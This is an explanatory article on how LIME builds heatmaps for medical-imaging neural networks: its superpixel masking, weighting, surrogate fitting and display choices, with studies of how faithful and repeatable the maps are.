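# LIME Heatmaps for Neural Networks in Medical Imaging: How They Are Made and How Far to Trust Them

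## What a heatmap on a medical scan is meant to show

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed it for any classifier, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks that analyze X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and pathology slides. For an image, LIME produces a heatmap, an overlay that scores each region by its influence on the network's output.

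Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained networks to sort chest CT images from an Iraqi cancer centre into "cancer" and "not cancer". Suppose one of these networks labels a slice "cancer". LIME hides parts of the slice at random, records how the output changes, and colours the parts that mattered most, perhaps a patch in one lung. The colour is an estimate of how much the output depended on that patch. Most people will take it to mean that the network found a tumour there, and they may be right, but the colour does not show whether the patch contains a tumour or whether the same patch would be coloured on a second run or with a second network.

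### The network behind the label

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The last step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a scan slice might get 0.97 for "cancer" and 0.03 for "not cancer". LIME normally works with this probability. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that it indicates how strongly the model favours a label, not how dependable the prediction is, and that a network can give a wrong answer a high probability.

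How a network turns pixels into a probability depends on its architecture, which is the layout of its layers. Training adjusts numbers called weights but leaves this layout unchanged. Poudel and Veksler used two families of architecture. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges, and its later layers combine these into larger patterns. Their own CNN had six convolutional layers, with filters three pixels square. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Its attention layers mix information between patches, however far apart they are. Poudel and Veksler's lung version cut each image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches.

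Training starts from a set of weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs match the labels on the training images. A network whose starting weights are random is said to learn "from scratch". Those weights are fixed by the seed, a number that initialises the random number generator. The seed can also govern other chance elements. *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) lists the split between training and test data and the randomness of the optimisation. Changing the seed therefore produces a different network, even if the training procedure stays the same. The difference may not be obvious at first. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks' accuracy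 varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Instead of starting with random weights, a developer can use pretraining, which means starting with weights from a network already trained on another task, most often classifying everyday photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. Poudel and Veksler's third network, a CNN called ResNet50, began this way. They froze its pretrained weights and trained only a few new layers on top, so the filters that processed their CT images had been learned entirely from pictures of ordinary objects.

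Researchers have long disagreed about how much pretraining helps. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that it brought little benefit on two large medical tasks. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found average accuracy gains of 5.18 to 18.41 percentage points on four retinal tasks. Those averages compare different mixes of architectures, which makes them slightly harder to interpret, but the same vision transformer also reached 96.86% on retinal scans with pretraining and 88.04% without. Developers can also start from weights trained on medical images, though *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes the evidence that these outperform ImageNet weights as mixed.

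### Explaining one prediction after training

A LIME heatmap is a post hoc local explanation, meaning that it explains a single prediction and is computed after training, without changing the network. These terms come from a scheme for pathology in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026). An intrinsic explanation, by contrast, is part of the model's own computation, and a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole population of cases. LIME is also model-agnostic, since it only requires feeding in images and reading the outputs. Poudel and Veksler could therefore run the same procedure on a CNN and a transformer, and a hospital could in principle run it on a commercial product whose vendor keeps the inner workings secret.

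Several other methods produce similar-looking overlays, and writers often call all of them saliency maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to small changes. It takes them at the last convolutional layer of a CNN and draws a coarse map of the regions that matter for a label. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing credit fairly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image to the real one. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses occlusion, which covers one portion of the image after another with a grey square and tracks how the output changes.

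LIME is one of the best known of these methods, but its popularity varies a good deal by field. Of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 used any explanation method, and LIME was among the three most common. Of the 127 studies of photographs in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 31 used Grad-CAM and one used LIME.

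LIME makes its map using only a list of altered images and the network's outputs for them, so "attention", as papers often describe the map, is the wrong word. Poudel and Veksler use it throughout. In the technical sense, attention is a set of weights that a vision transformer computes while it processes an image, and LIME does not use them. It produces a map just as readily for Poudel and Veksler's six-layer CNN, which has no attention layers. The everyday sense is also wrong, because it suggests a gaze moving over the film and settling on something suspicious.

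### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help people decide when to trust a model. They argued that accuracy on held-out data was not enough, because real-world data often differ from the data at hand. Their opening example was medical but did not involve an image. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then judges whether that makes sense. They required such an explanation to have "local fidelity", meaning that it should match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, even if it fails elsewhere.

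They checked this on text, using classifiers of product reviews simple enough that they knew which words each one relied on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They had no comparable measurement for images, and they named medicine only as an area for future work.

Their best-known image experiment tested people's judgement instead. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

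They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, which the classifier labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They answered the same questions again after seeing the images with LIME's explanations. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

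| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment was meant to prove that explanations of individual predictions help people see when a classifier does not deserve trust, and why. The results support this for a small group, although no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without the explanations. The conditions also favoured LIME. The researchers had planted the flaw and confirmed it on the 60 extra photographs, so they knew what a correct explanation would look like, and anyone could tell the snow from the dog. A radiologist looking at a coloured patch of lung does not know what the correct explanation is, and the patch may well contain several things at once.

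### What people want from the map

Radiologists mostly want help finding abnormalities. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. The radiologists rated the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential information on the screen. Several said they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI's output, then go back to any spot where the two differ. This requires the heatmap to mark the abnormality, and one AI expert warned that a confidence score does not guarantee that it will. The four radiologists in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* liked the idea of software that marks relevant areas in advance, but they favoured explanations in text.

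People who build or buy a network use the heatmap differently, to check what the network relies on. Durak and colleagues describe networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat it. Such a drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A heatmap that highlights the drain is useless for finding the collapsed lung, but it correctly shows the person checking the network that the network relied on a shortcut.

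Heatmaps are also used to persuade clinicians to trust a network. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a typical example in which a team trained a network on 12,446 kidney CT images, explained it with LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and reported that the explanations could make clinicians more willing to accept it. The review notes that the team did not measure whether the explanations were faithful or stable. One of the Thai radiologists said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy". This is a problem because a wrong heatmap can be as persuasive as a right one. Durak and colleagues warn that explanations may sometimes reinforce misplaced trust.

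The most ambitious use is to find signs of disease that doctors do not yet know. *LAYER*, a study of low back pain that did not rely on LIME, computed saliency scores for separate layers of tissue and tested whether each layer's score was associated with myofascial pain, which arises in muscle and the tissue around it. If a network can diagnose a condition from tissue that doctors usually ignore, a map might show them where to look. But this works only if the region is related to the disease itself, and it is much easier to find a region that correlates with the label in one dataset.

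### Five meanings of "reliable"

Because these uses make different demands, someone who calls a heatmap reliable could be answering any of five questions:

- Does it repeat, so that a second run of LIME on the same network and image gives a similar map?
- Does it follow the network, so that the highlighted regions are the ones that change the output?
- Does it find the disease, so that it overlaps the region experts marked as diseased?
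- Does it agree between networks, so that separately trained networks yield similar maps for the same image?
- Does it identify causes, so that the highlighted features have a causal link to the disease and do not merely accompany the label?

A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others. A method that always coloured the centre of the image would produce the same map on every run and for every network, but it would reveal nothing about any of them. The map of the chest drain could show exactly what its network used and still miss the disease. Durak and colleagues worry more about a map that covers the lesion but does not reflect what the network computed, because nobody can tell it from a genuine one by looking.

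Terminology also varies between papers. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays, not including LIME, and found that each failed at least one of four criteria. One criterion was "repeatability", meaning similarity between the maps of two separately trained networks with the same architecture. That belongs under agreement between networks, and it is a much harder test than running LIME twice on one network. Innani and colleagues use "causal validity" for whether a highlighted feature influences the model's prediction, which is the second question in the list, not the fifth.

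Until recently, radiology researchers rarely measured the quality of explanations. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, in which 179 of 490 deep learning studies included some form of explanation and only one of those 179 used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

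## How LIME produces a heatmap from one scan

LIME makes a heatmap in five steps. It divides the scan into small regions, makes many copies with random regions hidden, runs the network on every copy, fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, and colours the regions according to the numbers in that formula. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives all the equations for the default image version, and *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes the same defaults. Poudel and Veksler used the default regions on their lung CT slices, with 1,000 altered copies per slice.

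### Cutting the scan into superpixels

Each region is a superpixel, a group of neighbouring pixels of similar colour or brightness. By default, LIME finds superpixels with the quickshift algorithm, which represents each pixel as a point in five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. Quickshift links each point to a nearby point in a denser area. Pixels whose links lead to the same dense spot form one superpixel, and every pixel belongs to exactly one. According to LIME's documentation, a greyscale image is first converted to colour. Its three colour channels are then identical, so quickshift groups the pixels by brightness and position alone.

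The network plays no part in dividing the scan into superpixels. The borders follow visible edges, and a nodule may share its superpixel with a piece of blood vessel or lie across several superpixels. The number of superpixels also varies. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 on average. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) usually got 20 to 40 from small pathology images (96 by 96 pixels). They note that quickshift has no setting that fixes the number directly.

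Using superpixels also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain the label. An X-ray network that relied on overall exposure would pose the same problem.

### Hiding superpixels at random

The superpixels are numbered from 1 to d. For each altered copy, LIME in effect flips a fair coin for every superpixel. The results form a list z of ones and zeros, where zⱼ = 1 means that LIME leaves superpixel j unchanged ("on") and zⱼ = 0 means that LIME hides it ("off").

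The network needs a complete image, so something has to take the place of the hidden pixels. This replacement is the fill, and by default it is the superpixel's own mean colour. Write xᵤ for the value of pixel u in the scan, Jⱼ for the set of pixels in superpixel j, and |Jⱼ| for how many there are. The fill for every pixel u in Jⱼ is then

rᵤ = (1 / |Jⱼ|) · Σ xᵥ, with the sum running over all pixels v in Jⱼ,

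and the value of pixel u in the altered copy is

zⱼ · xᵤ + (1 − zⱼ) · rᵤ.

This equals xᵤ if the superpixel is on and rᵤ if it is off. For a colour image, LIME does the same in each channel. The user can also choose one fixed colour for all superpixels that are off, as Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues did with black.

The default fill only partly hides a superpixel. It flattens the texture inside but keeps the average brightness and the outline. Lindl and colleagues found that LIME has trouble when the fill looks much like the original region, or when the outline alone reveals the content. In one photograph labelled "band-aid", neither the default fill nor seven other simple rules for choosing a colour made the band-aid the top superpixel.

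LIME then runs the network on each copy and records the output yᵢ for copy i, usually the probability of one label. This used to be slow, and in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network.

Because a coin flip decides whether each superpixel is on or off, a typical copy of a scan with 60 superpixels has about 30 off, and about 97% of copies have between 22 and 38 off. A set of 1,000 copies will almost never include one that lacks only one or two superpixels. So although the L in LIME stands for "local", the heatmap is based almost entirely on scans with about half their superpixels replaced. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) makes this one of its main criticisms of the method.

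### Giving the copies different weights

LIME tries to stay close to the original scan by giving each copy a weight, so that copies with less hidden count for more. The weight of copy i is

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²),

where Dᵢ is the distance between the copy and the original scan, and ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The default width ν is 0.25. LIME measures the distance between the copy's list of ones and zeros and the original's list, which is all ones, and it does not compare the pixels. The default measure is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If s of the d superpixels are off, it comes to

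Dᵢ = 1 − √(1 − s/d).

The weight therefore depends only on the share of superpixels that are off. A copy with a tenth of them off has a weight of 0.98, one with half off 0.50, and one with three quarters off 0.14. With 60 superpixels, nearly all copies have weights between 0.29 and 0.72. The more complete copies therefore count more in the fit, but the weighting cannot make up for the nearly complete copies that LIME never generated.

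Counting superpixels is also a crude way to measure how much a scan has changed, because hiding a superpixel that covers a tenth of the lung counts the same as hiding one of a few dozen pixels. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, a separate implementation of LIME, the cosine distance is only a rough approximation, and a poor one if the regions differ greatly in size.

Published descriptions of the weighting step don't all match. Poudel and Veksler describe the distance as Euclidean, or straight-line. The LIME documentation also describes the weighting function as taking Euclidean distances, yet lists cosine as the default for images. Tan and colleagues write the weight as exp(−s/σ²), where σ is the width and s, the number of hidden superpixels, replaces the squared cosine distance. For a scan with 20 superpixels, half of them hidden, their formula gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at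 the default width, while Garreau and Mardaoui's gives 0.50.

### Fitting the surrogate

LIME now has 1,000 lists of ones and zeros, 1,000 outputs and 1,000 weights. It fits a weighted linear model, the surrogate, which predicts the network's output from the lists alone:

ŷᵢ = β₀ + β₁zᵢ₁ + β₂zᵢ₂ + … + β_d zᵢ_d.

Here ŷᵢ is the surrogate's output for copy i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is on in that copy. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's output when everything is off. Each βⱼ is the coefficient of superpixel j, the amount that the surrogate adds when that superpixel is on. These coefficients are what the heatmap displays. LIME chooses them by ridge regression, which means that it makes the following quantity as small as possible:

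Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ².

The first sum adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the weight of its copy. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and λ (1 by default) sets its strength. Garreau and Mardaoui treat the penalty as negligible because 1,000 copies far outnumber the superpixels. Tan and colleagues argue instead that the weights are so small that the penalty dominates the error term and pushes the coefficients towards zero. That would be true if the weights were 10⁻⁷⁰, but not if they were around 0.5.

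Ribeiro and colleagues had stated the method more generally. In their version, LIME picks the explanation g, from some family of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates f near the image x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω measures how complicated g is. Their own image version differed from today's software in several ways. It used grey as the fill and straight-line distance. It also drew the number of superpixels to keep at random, so nearly complete copies were much more common than they are with coin flips. And it first selected a small number of superpixels (ten in their photograph example) and fitted coefficients only for those.

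Poudel and Veksler describe Ω as a penalty that limits the number of highlighted superpixels, but they also say that their surrogate was a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without removing any. The default software gives every superpixel a coefficient, and the display then shows only a few superpixels.

### An example with three superpixels

Suppose a scan has only three superpixels: a nodule A, a rib B and a strip of image border C. Suppose also that the network's probability of "cancer" is

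0.05 + 0.50A + 0.10C + 0.30AC,

where each letter is 1 if the superpixel is on and 0 if it is off. The rib has no effect. The nodule adds 0.50 on its own and the border adds 0.10, and the two together add a further 0.30. Perhaps the border contains a hospital marker that the network has learned to combine with the look of a nodule. For the whole scan the output is 0.95.

There are eight possible copies. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example weights them equally and ignores the ridge penalty. The coefficient of a superpixel is the mean output of the four copies with it on, minus the mean output of the four copies with it off. This gives 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 for the nodule and 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 for the border. The rib's coefficient is 0, and the table leaves it out because it doesn't affect the output. The intercept is −0.025.

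| Nodule A | Border C | Network's output | Surrogate's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.075 |
| on | off | 0.55 | 0.625 | −0.075 |
| off | on | 0.15 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| on | on | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.075 |

The surrogate does well overall, ranking the nodule above the border and giving the rib zero weight. But it predicts 0.875 for the doctor's actual scan, compared with the network's 0.95, and a negative probability for the empty scan.

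The linear model misses how the nodule and border combine, because it has only one coefficient for the border, whether or not the nodule is visible. In the network, hiding the border lowers the output by 0.40 if the nodule is visible (from 0.95 to 0.55) and by only 0.10 if it is not. LIME's coefficient is 0.25, the average of the two, which is wrong in both cases. A reader who took it at face value would expect an output of about 0.70 with only the border hidden, but the actual output is 0.55.

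Suppose a second network's output is 0.05 + 0.65A + 0.25C, with no term combining A and C. It also gives 0.95 for the whole scan and 0.05 for the empty one, and LIME's coefficients are again 0.65, 0 and 0.25. The two heatmaps are identical, so they don't show that one network relies much more heavily on the border than the other when a nodule is present.

The default weights would shift the first network's coefficients to about 0.73 for the nodule and 0.33 for the border, closer to how the network behaves near the complete scan. With only three superpixels, enough of the copies are nearly complete to cause this shift.

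### What the coefficients converge to

LIME works from a random sample of copies, so its coefficients contain some chance error. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that this error vanishes as the number of copies grows. For a fixed division into superpixels, a fixed fill and a fixed width, the coefficients settle on a limit that depends only on the network and the image. Their theorem covers the fit without the ridge penalty. It guarantees that the coefficients lie within a distance ε of the limit, except with probability η, once the number of copies n is of the order of

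max(M, M²) · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²,

where M is the largest value that the output can take (1 for a probability).

This condition doesn't help in deciding how many copies to use, because with 60 superpixels and the default width, d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) alone is more than 10⁴⁰. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that it gives poor control when there are many superpixels or the width is small. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues instead raised the number of copies until repeated runs gave consistent coefficients, and settled on 10,000.

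The more useful result is the formula for the limit:

βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁ · E[πf] + σ₂ · E[πzⱼf] + σ₃ · Σ E[πzₖf] }, with the sum running over all superpixels k other than j.

E means the average over all the copies that the coin flips could produce, f is the network's output for a copy, and π is the copy's weight. The numbers c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the width. So the limit consists of a few weighted averages of the network's output. It becomes much simpler when the width ν is very large and all copies have equal weight. Then c tends to 1/4, σ₁ to −1/2, σ₂ to 1 and σ₃ to 0, and the result is

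βⱼ = 2 · (mean output with superpixel j on − mean output over all copies).

Each superpixel is on in half of the copies, so its coefficient equals the mean output with the superpixel on minus the mean output with it off, as in the three-superpixel example. A coefficient of 0.25 therefore means that the output is 0.25 higher on average when the region is visible, across copies with a random half of the other regions hidden. Hiding only that region in the original scan may not lower the probability by 0.25.

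The formula also shows that the limit is linear in the network's output, so if the output is the sum of two parts, each coefficient is the sum of the coefficients for those parts. If a hospital averaged the probabilities from three networks, LIME's limit for the average would be the average of the limits for the three networks, provided that the superpixels were the same. If a network has two labels whose probabilities add up to one, the limiting map for "not cancer" is the one for "cancer" with every sign reversed.

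### Simple models as a test

Garreau and Mardaoui then asked whether the limit makes sense for models so simple that anyone can see what the explanation ought to be. One is a linear model, which multiplies every pixel value xᵤ by a fixed number aᵤ and adds up the results. Its coefficients are

βⱼ = Σ aᵤ · (xᵤ − rᵤ), with the sum running over all pixels u in superpixel j.

For a linear model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum of each pixel's weight, aᵤ, multiplied by how much the fill changes that pixel. Suppose the model responds to the total brightness of a region, so that aᵤ is the same for every pixel in it. The default fill replaces the pixels with their mean, so the changes add up to zero and the region gets a coefficient of zero, even if the prediction depends heavily on it. Real networks are not linear, but the risk is clear for diseases that show up as an evenly bright area. A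 black fill can miss dark areas because it barely changes them. Garreau and Mardaoui show a superpixel of a handwritten digit that gets a coefficient of zero because it was already black, although the model's weights for its pixels are large. The dark pocket of air beside a collapsed lung could disappear from a heatmap in the same way.

The result for linear models led them to a link with another heatmap method, integrated gradients. If a network is smooth, a linear model can roughly stand in for it between the fully filled image and the original. Take gᵤ, the average gradient at pixel u on the straight path between those two images, as the multiplier. The formula then becomes

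βⱼ ≈ Σ gᵤ · (xᵤ − rᵤ), with the sum again running over all pixels u in superpixel j,

which is the sum of the integrated gradients inside the superpixel. This needs only 20 gradient calculations, against 1,000 runs of the network for LIME.

To test how well this holds, they compared the top five superpixels from both methods on 1,000 images per network. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. The index was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers, both on tiny photographs. On full-sized photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, so roughly two or three of the five superpixels matched. Random choice would give about 0.05. The link therefore exists but is weak for the kind of network that hospitals would use, and it does not hold at all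 for models that are not smooth, such as random forests.

Their other simple model, a shape detector, probably matters more for medical images. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fill is black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, which is exactly right. But if the shape lies across p superpixels, each of them gets only about

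1 / 2^(p−1)

when the width is large. The reason is simple. The detector works only if all p superpixels are on. Given that one of them is on, the other p − 1 are all on with probability 1/2^(p−1), and if it is off the output is always 0. Two superpixels get about 0.5 each, and four get about 0.125 each. It doesn't matter how the shape is divided, so a sliver of it in a second superpixel is enough to halve the first one's coefficient.

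Together with linearity, this can seriously distort comparisons between regions. For example, half of a network's output might come from a lesion detector and half from a detector of a hospital marker. Hiding the marker, or any part of the lesion, then lowers the output for the full scan by 0.5. If the marker fits into one superpixel and the lesion lies across four, the marker gets a coefficient of 0.5 and each part of the lesion gets about 0.06. The marker looks eight times as important as any part of the lesion, although the network relies on both equally. If quickshift splits up the marker, its coefficients can shrink in the same way.

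### How well the surrogate fits

Everything so far has described the surrogate, and a heatmap is an explanation of the network only if the surrogate imitates the network well. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ · (yᵢ − ȳ)².

The upper sum contains the surrogate's squared errors. The lower sum contains the squared differences between the network's outputs and their weighted mean ȳ, so it measures how much the network's output varies across the copies. R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the network on every copy and 0 when it does no better than predicting ȳ every time. In the three-superpixel example, the squared errors of the eight copies add up to 0.045 and the squared differences from the mean add up to 1.015, so R² is about 0.96.

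Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, explain why a low R² is a particular problem for LIME. Methods that mask part of an image and report the change in output, or that compute gradients, work on the network directly. LIME first replaces the network with a surrogate and then interprets the surrogate. If the surrogate fits the network poorly, they write, the coefficients "cannot be treated as explanations". At an R² of 0.1, the map leaves out nine tenths of the variation in the network's output as regions are hidden, and readers can't tell this by looking at the map.

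A map with a low R² can still point to the right place. For the shape detector with equal weights, R² is p / (2^p − 1), which gives 1 for one superpixel, 0.67 for two and 0.27 for four. In the four-superpixel case, as the number of copies grows, the coefficient of each correct superpixel approaches 0.125 and all the others approach zero. But the coefficients no longer describe what happens when a region is hidden, and because the surrogate leaves so much variation unexplained, LIME needs many more copies to distinguish a true 0.125 from chance.

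A high R² does not guarantee a reliable heatmap either. In the example, R² was 0.96, yet the surrogate did not capture the interaction between the nodule and the border. Re Depaolini and Hasson combined 60 networks that predicted how authentic people found computer-generated pictures. The surrogates for this ensemble reached an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but LIME's maps correlated only moderately (about 0.5 to 0.6) with maps made by masking the images directly. According to the documentation of ELI5, another software library that includes a version of LIME, a surrogate can also score well because the altered samples are too easy and uniform, or because the weights make only samples very close to the original count. The software also inflates R² slightly by computing it on the same copies that it used for the fit. With 60 superpixels and 1,000 copies, R² would be about 0.06 even if the outputs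 were pure noise.

Checking the fit takes almost no extra work. The LIME software calculates R² along with the coefficients and returns the surrogate's output for the unaltered scan, which users can compare with the network's output. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that users should see an estimate of how faithful each explanation is, but Poudel and Veksler, for example, report no R² for their maps.

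### From coefficients to colours

By default, the LIME software marks the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients. Strictly speaking, this is not yet a heatmap, because all five look equally important. In the three-superpixel example, the nodule at 0.65 and the border at 0.25 would get the same outline. The default minimum coefficient is zero, so the software also marks superpixels with very little influence. If a network gave a scan a probability of 0.99 almost no matter which superpixels were hidden, the software would still mark up to five regions, chosen largely by chance.

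The choice of five is arbitrary. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten superpixels for their photographs. Lindl and colleagues also show ten, but they choose them by absolute weight, so superpixels with strongly negative weights can be among the ten. Moving from five to ten doubles the number of marked regions even though the network and the surrogate stay the same.

A heatmap that shows only positive coefficients hides the evidence against a label. A region that greatly lowers the probability of "cancer" looks the same as a region that has no effect. If the network has only two labels, the signs are reversed for the other label, so its map shows the hidden regions. Two people using the same scan, network and surrogate could therefore see entirely different regions if one maps "cancer" and the other maps "not cancer".

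A true heatmap colours all superpixels by their coefficients, so its appearance depends on the colour scale. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues used blue for positive and red for negative coefficients, with stronger colours for larger values, and kept the same symmetrical scale across images. Images that the network classified as tumour had strong blue regions, while those it classified as normal were almost white. The researchers concluded that the network classified an image as normal when it detected no signs of tumour. This is plausible, but the pattern would have been hidden if each image had its own scale, stretched to fit its largest coefficient, because the tiny values on the normal images would have appeared in full colour. Maps were also almost white when the researchers divided an image into 576 squares, because no single square had much effect on the output.

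The strength of a colour may have little to do with the region's coefficient. The developers of VisuaLIME wrote their own version partly because they found the colouring in the original package "somewhat misleading". They say that the original package bases a region's opacity on the brightness of the image inside it. On an X-ray, a reader could easily mistake a bright rib for an important region.

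## Why two runs of LIME on the same scan can highlight different regions

LIME hides superpixels at random, so a second run on the same network and scan uses different altered copies and gives slightly different coefficients. These chance errors change the heatmap noticeably when they are large compared with the gaps between the superpixels' coefficients. If the top superpixel has a coefficient of 0.60 and the next one 0.20, an error of 0.02 makes no visible difference. But if fifteen superpixels all have coefficients between 0.01 and 0.03, the same error reorders them, and the five the software highlights may change with every run.

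Someone repeating an analysis may also use different superpixels or a different fill. That changes what LIME measures, so the two maps can disagree even if rerunning each with the same settings would always produce the same map.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph, using 16,384 perturbed copies each time and changing only the random seed. The Jaccard index of the two maps was below 0.4. They also ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 highest-scoring superpixels from each run. At the default kernel width of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared 11 or 12 of their 20 superpixels. Two random selections of 20 would share about seven if the image had 60 superpixels, and about ten if it had 40.

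Lindl and colleagues also ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and found much better repeatability. They measured this with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the runs do not agree at all on how to rank the superpixels and 1 if they agree completely. The mean was 0.889, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs.

| | Tan and colleagues | Lindl and colleagues |
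|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original | straight-line | cosine (default) |
| Weight of a copy with 10 of 20 superpixels hidden | about 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| Copies per map | up to 16,384 | 1,000 (default) |
| What they compared | each run's own top 20 | the order of ten superpixels, chosen by their average over all runs |
| Result | Jaccard index of about 0.4 | Kendall's W of 0.889 |

The distance measure probably explains most of the gap. The number of copies cannot explain it, because the less repeatable maps used more copies. Tan and colleagues set the software to straight-line distance, as in the original 2016 paper, but kept the width of 0.25. That width suits the cosine distance, which never exceeds 1. The straight-line distance is the square root of the number of hidden superpixels, so it is 1 when one superpixel is hidden and about 5.5 when 30 are. By their formula, each additional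 hidden superpixel divides a copy's weight by e¹⁶, or about nine million.

With weights this small, the ridge penalty outweighs the errors and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The ranking then depends on the tiny differences that remain, which come from the few copies with the fewest superpixels hidden. A copy with 18 hidden has nine million times the weight of one with 19. Only a handful of the thousands of copies therefore affect the ranking, and they will be different in the next run.

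Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the weighting and the ridge penalty in turn. Giving all copies equal weight made LIME more repeatable at narrow widths, while removing the ridge penalty helped only a little. Neither change made much difference at a width of 5. At that width, a copy with half of its 40 superpixels hidden has a weight of about 0.45, close to the 0.50 it gets from the default software, so the results for a width of 5 are a better guide to default LIME than those for 0.25. At a width of 5, their own variant of LIME samples almost exactly as LIME does, and its Jaccard index with 1,024 copies was 0.66, which means two runs shared about 16 of 20 superpixels.

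The rest of the gap probably comes from the two measures. A top 20 usually includes superpixels with so little influence that chance largely decides their ranks. Lindl and colleagues left these out by looking only at the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that Kendall's W uses only ranks, so two maps with the same order but very different coefficients count as identical.

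Default LIME with 1,000 copies therefore seems to repeat fairly well for the strongest superpixels, at least on everyday photographs, but changing one option can make its maps unstable. If Poudel and Veksler used the straight-line distance they describe, at the default width, their lung maps may be close to the unstable case. If they used the default distance and described it loosely, the maps are probably much more repeatable.

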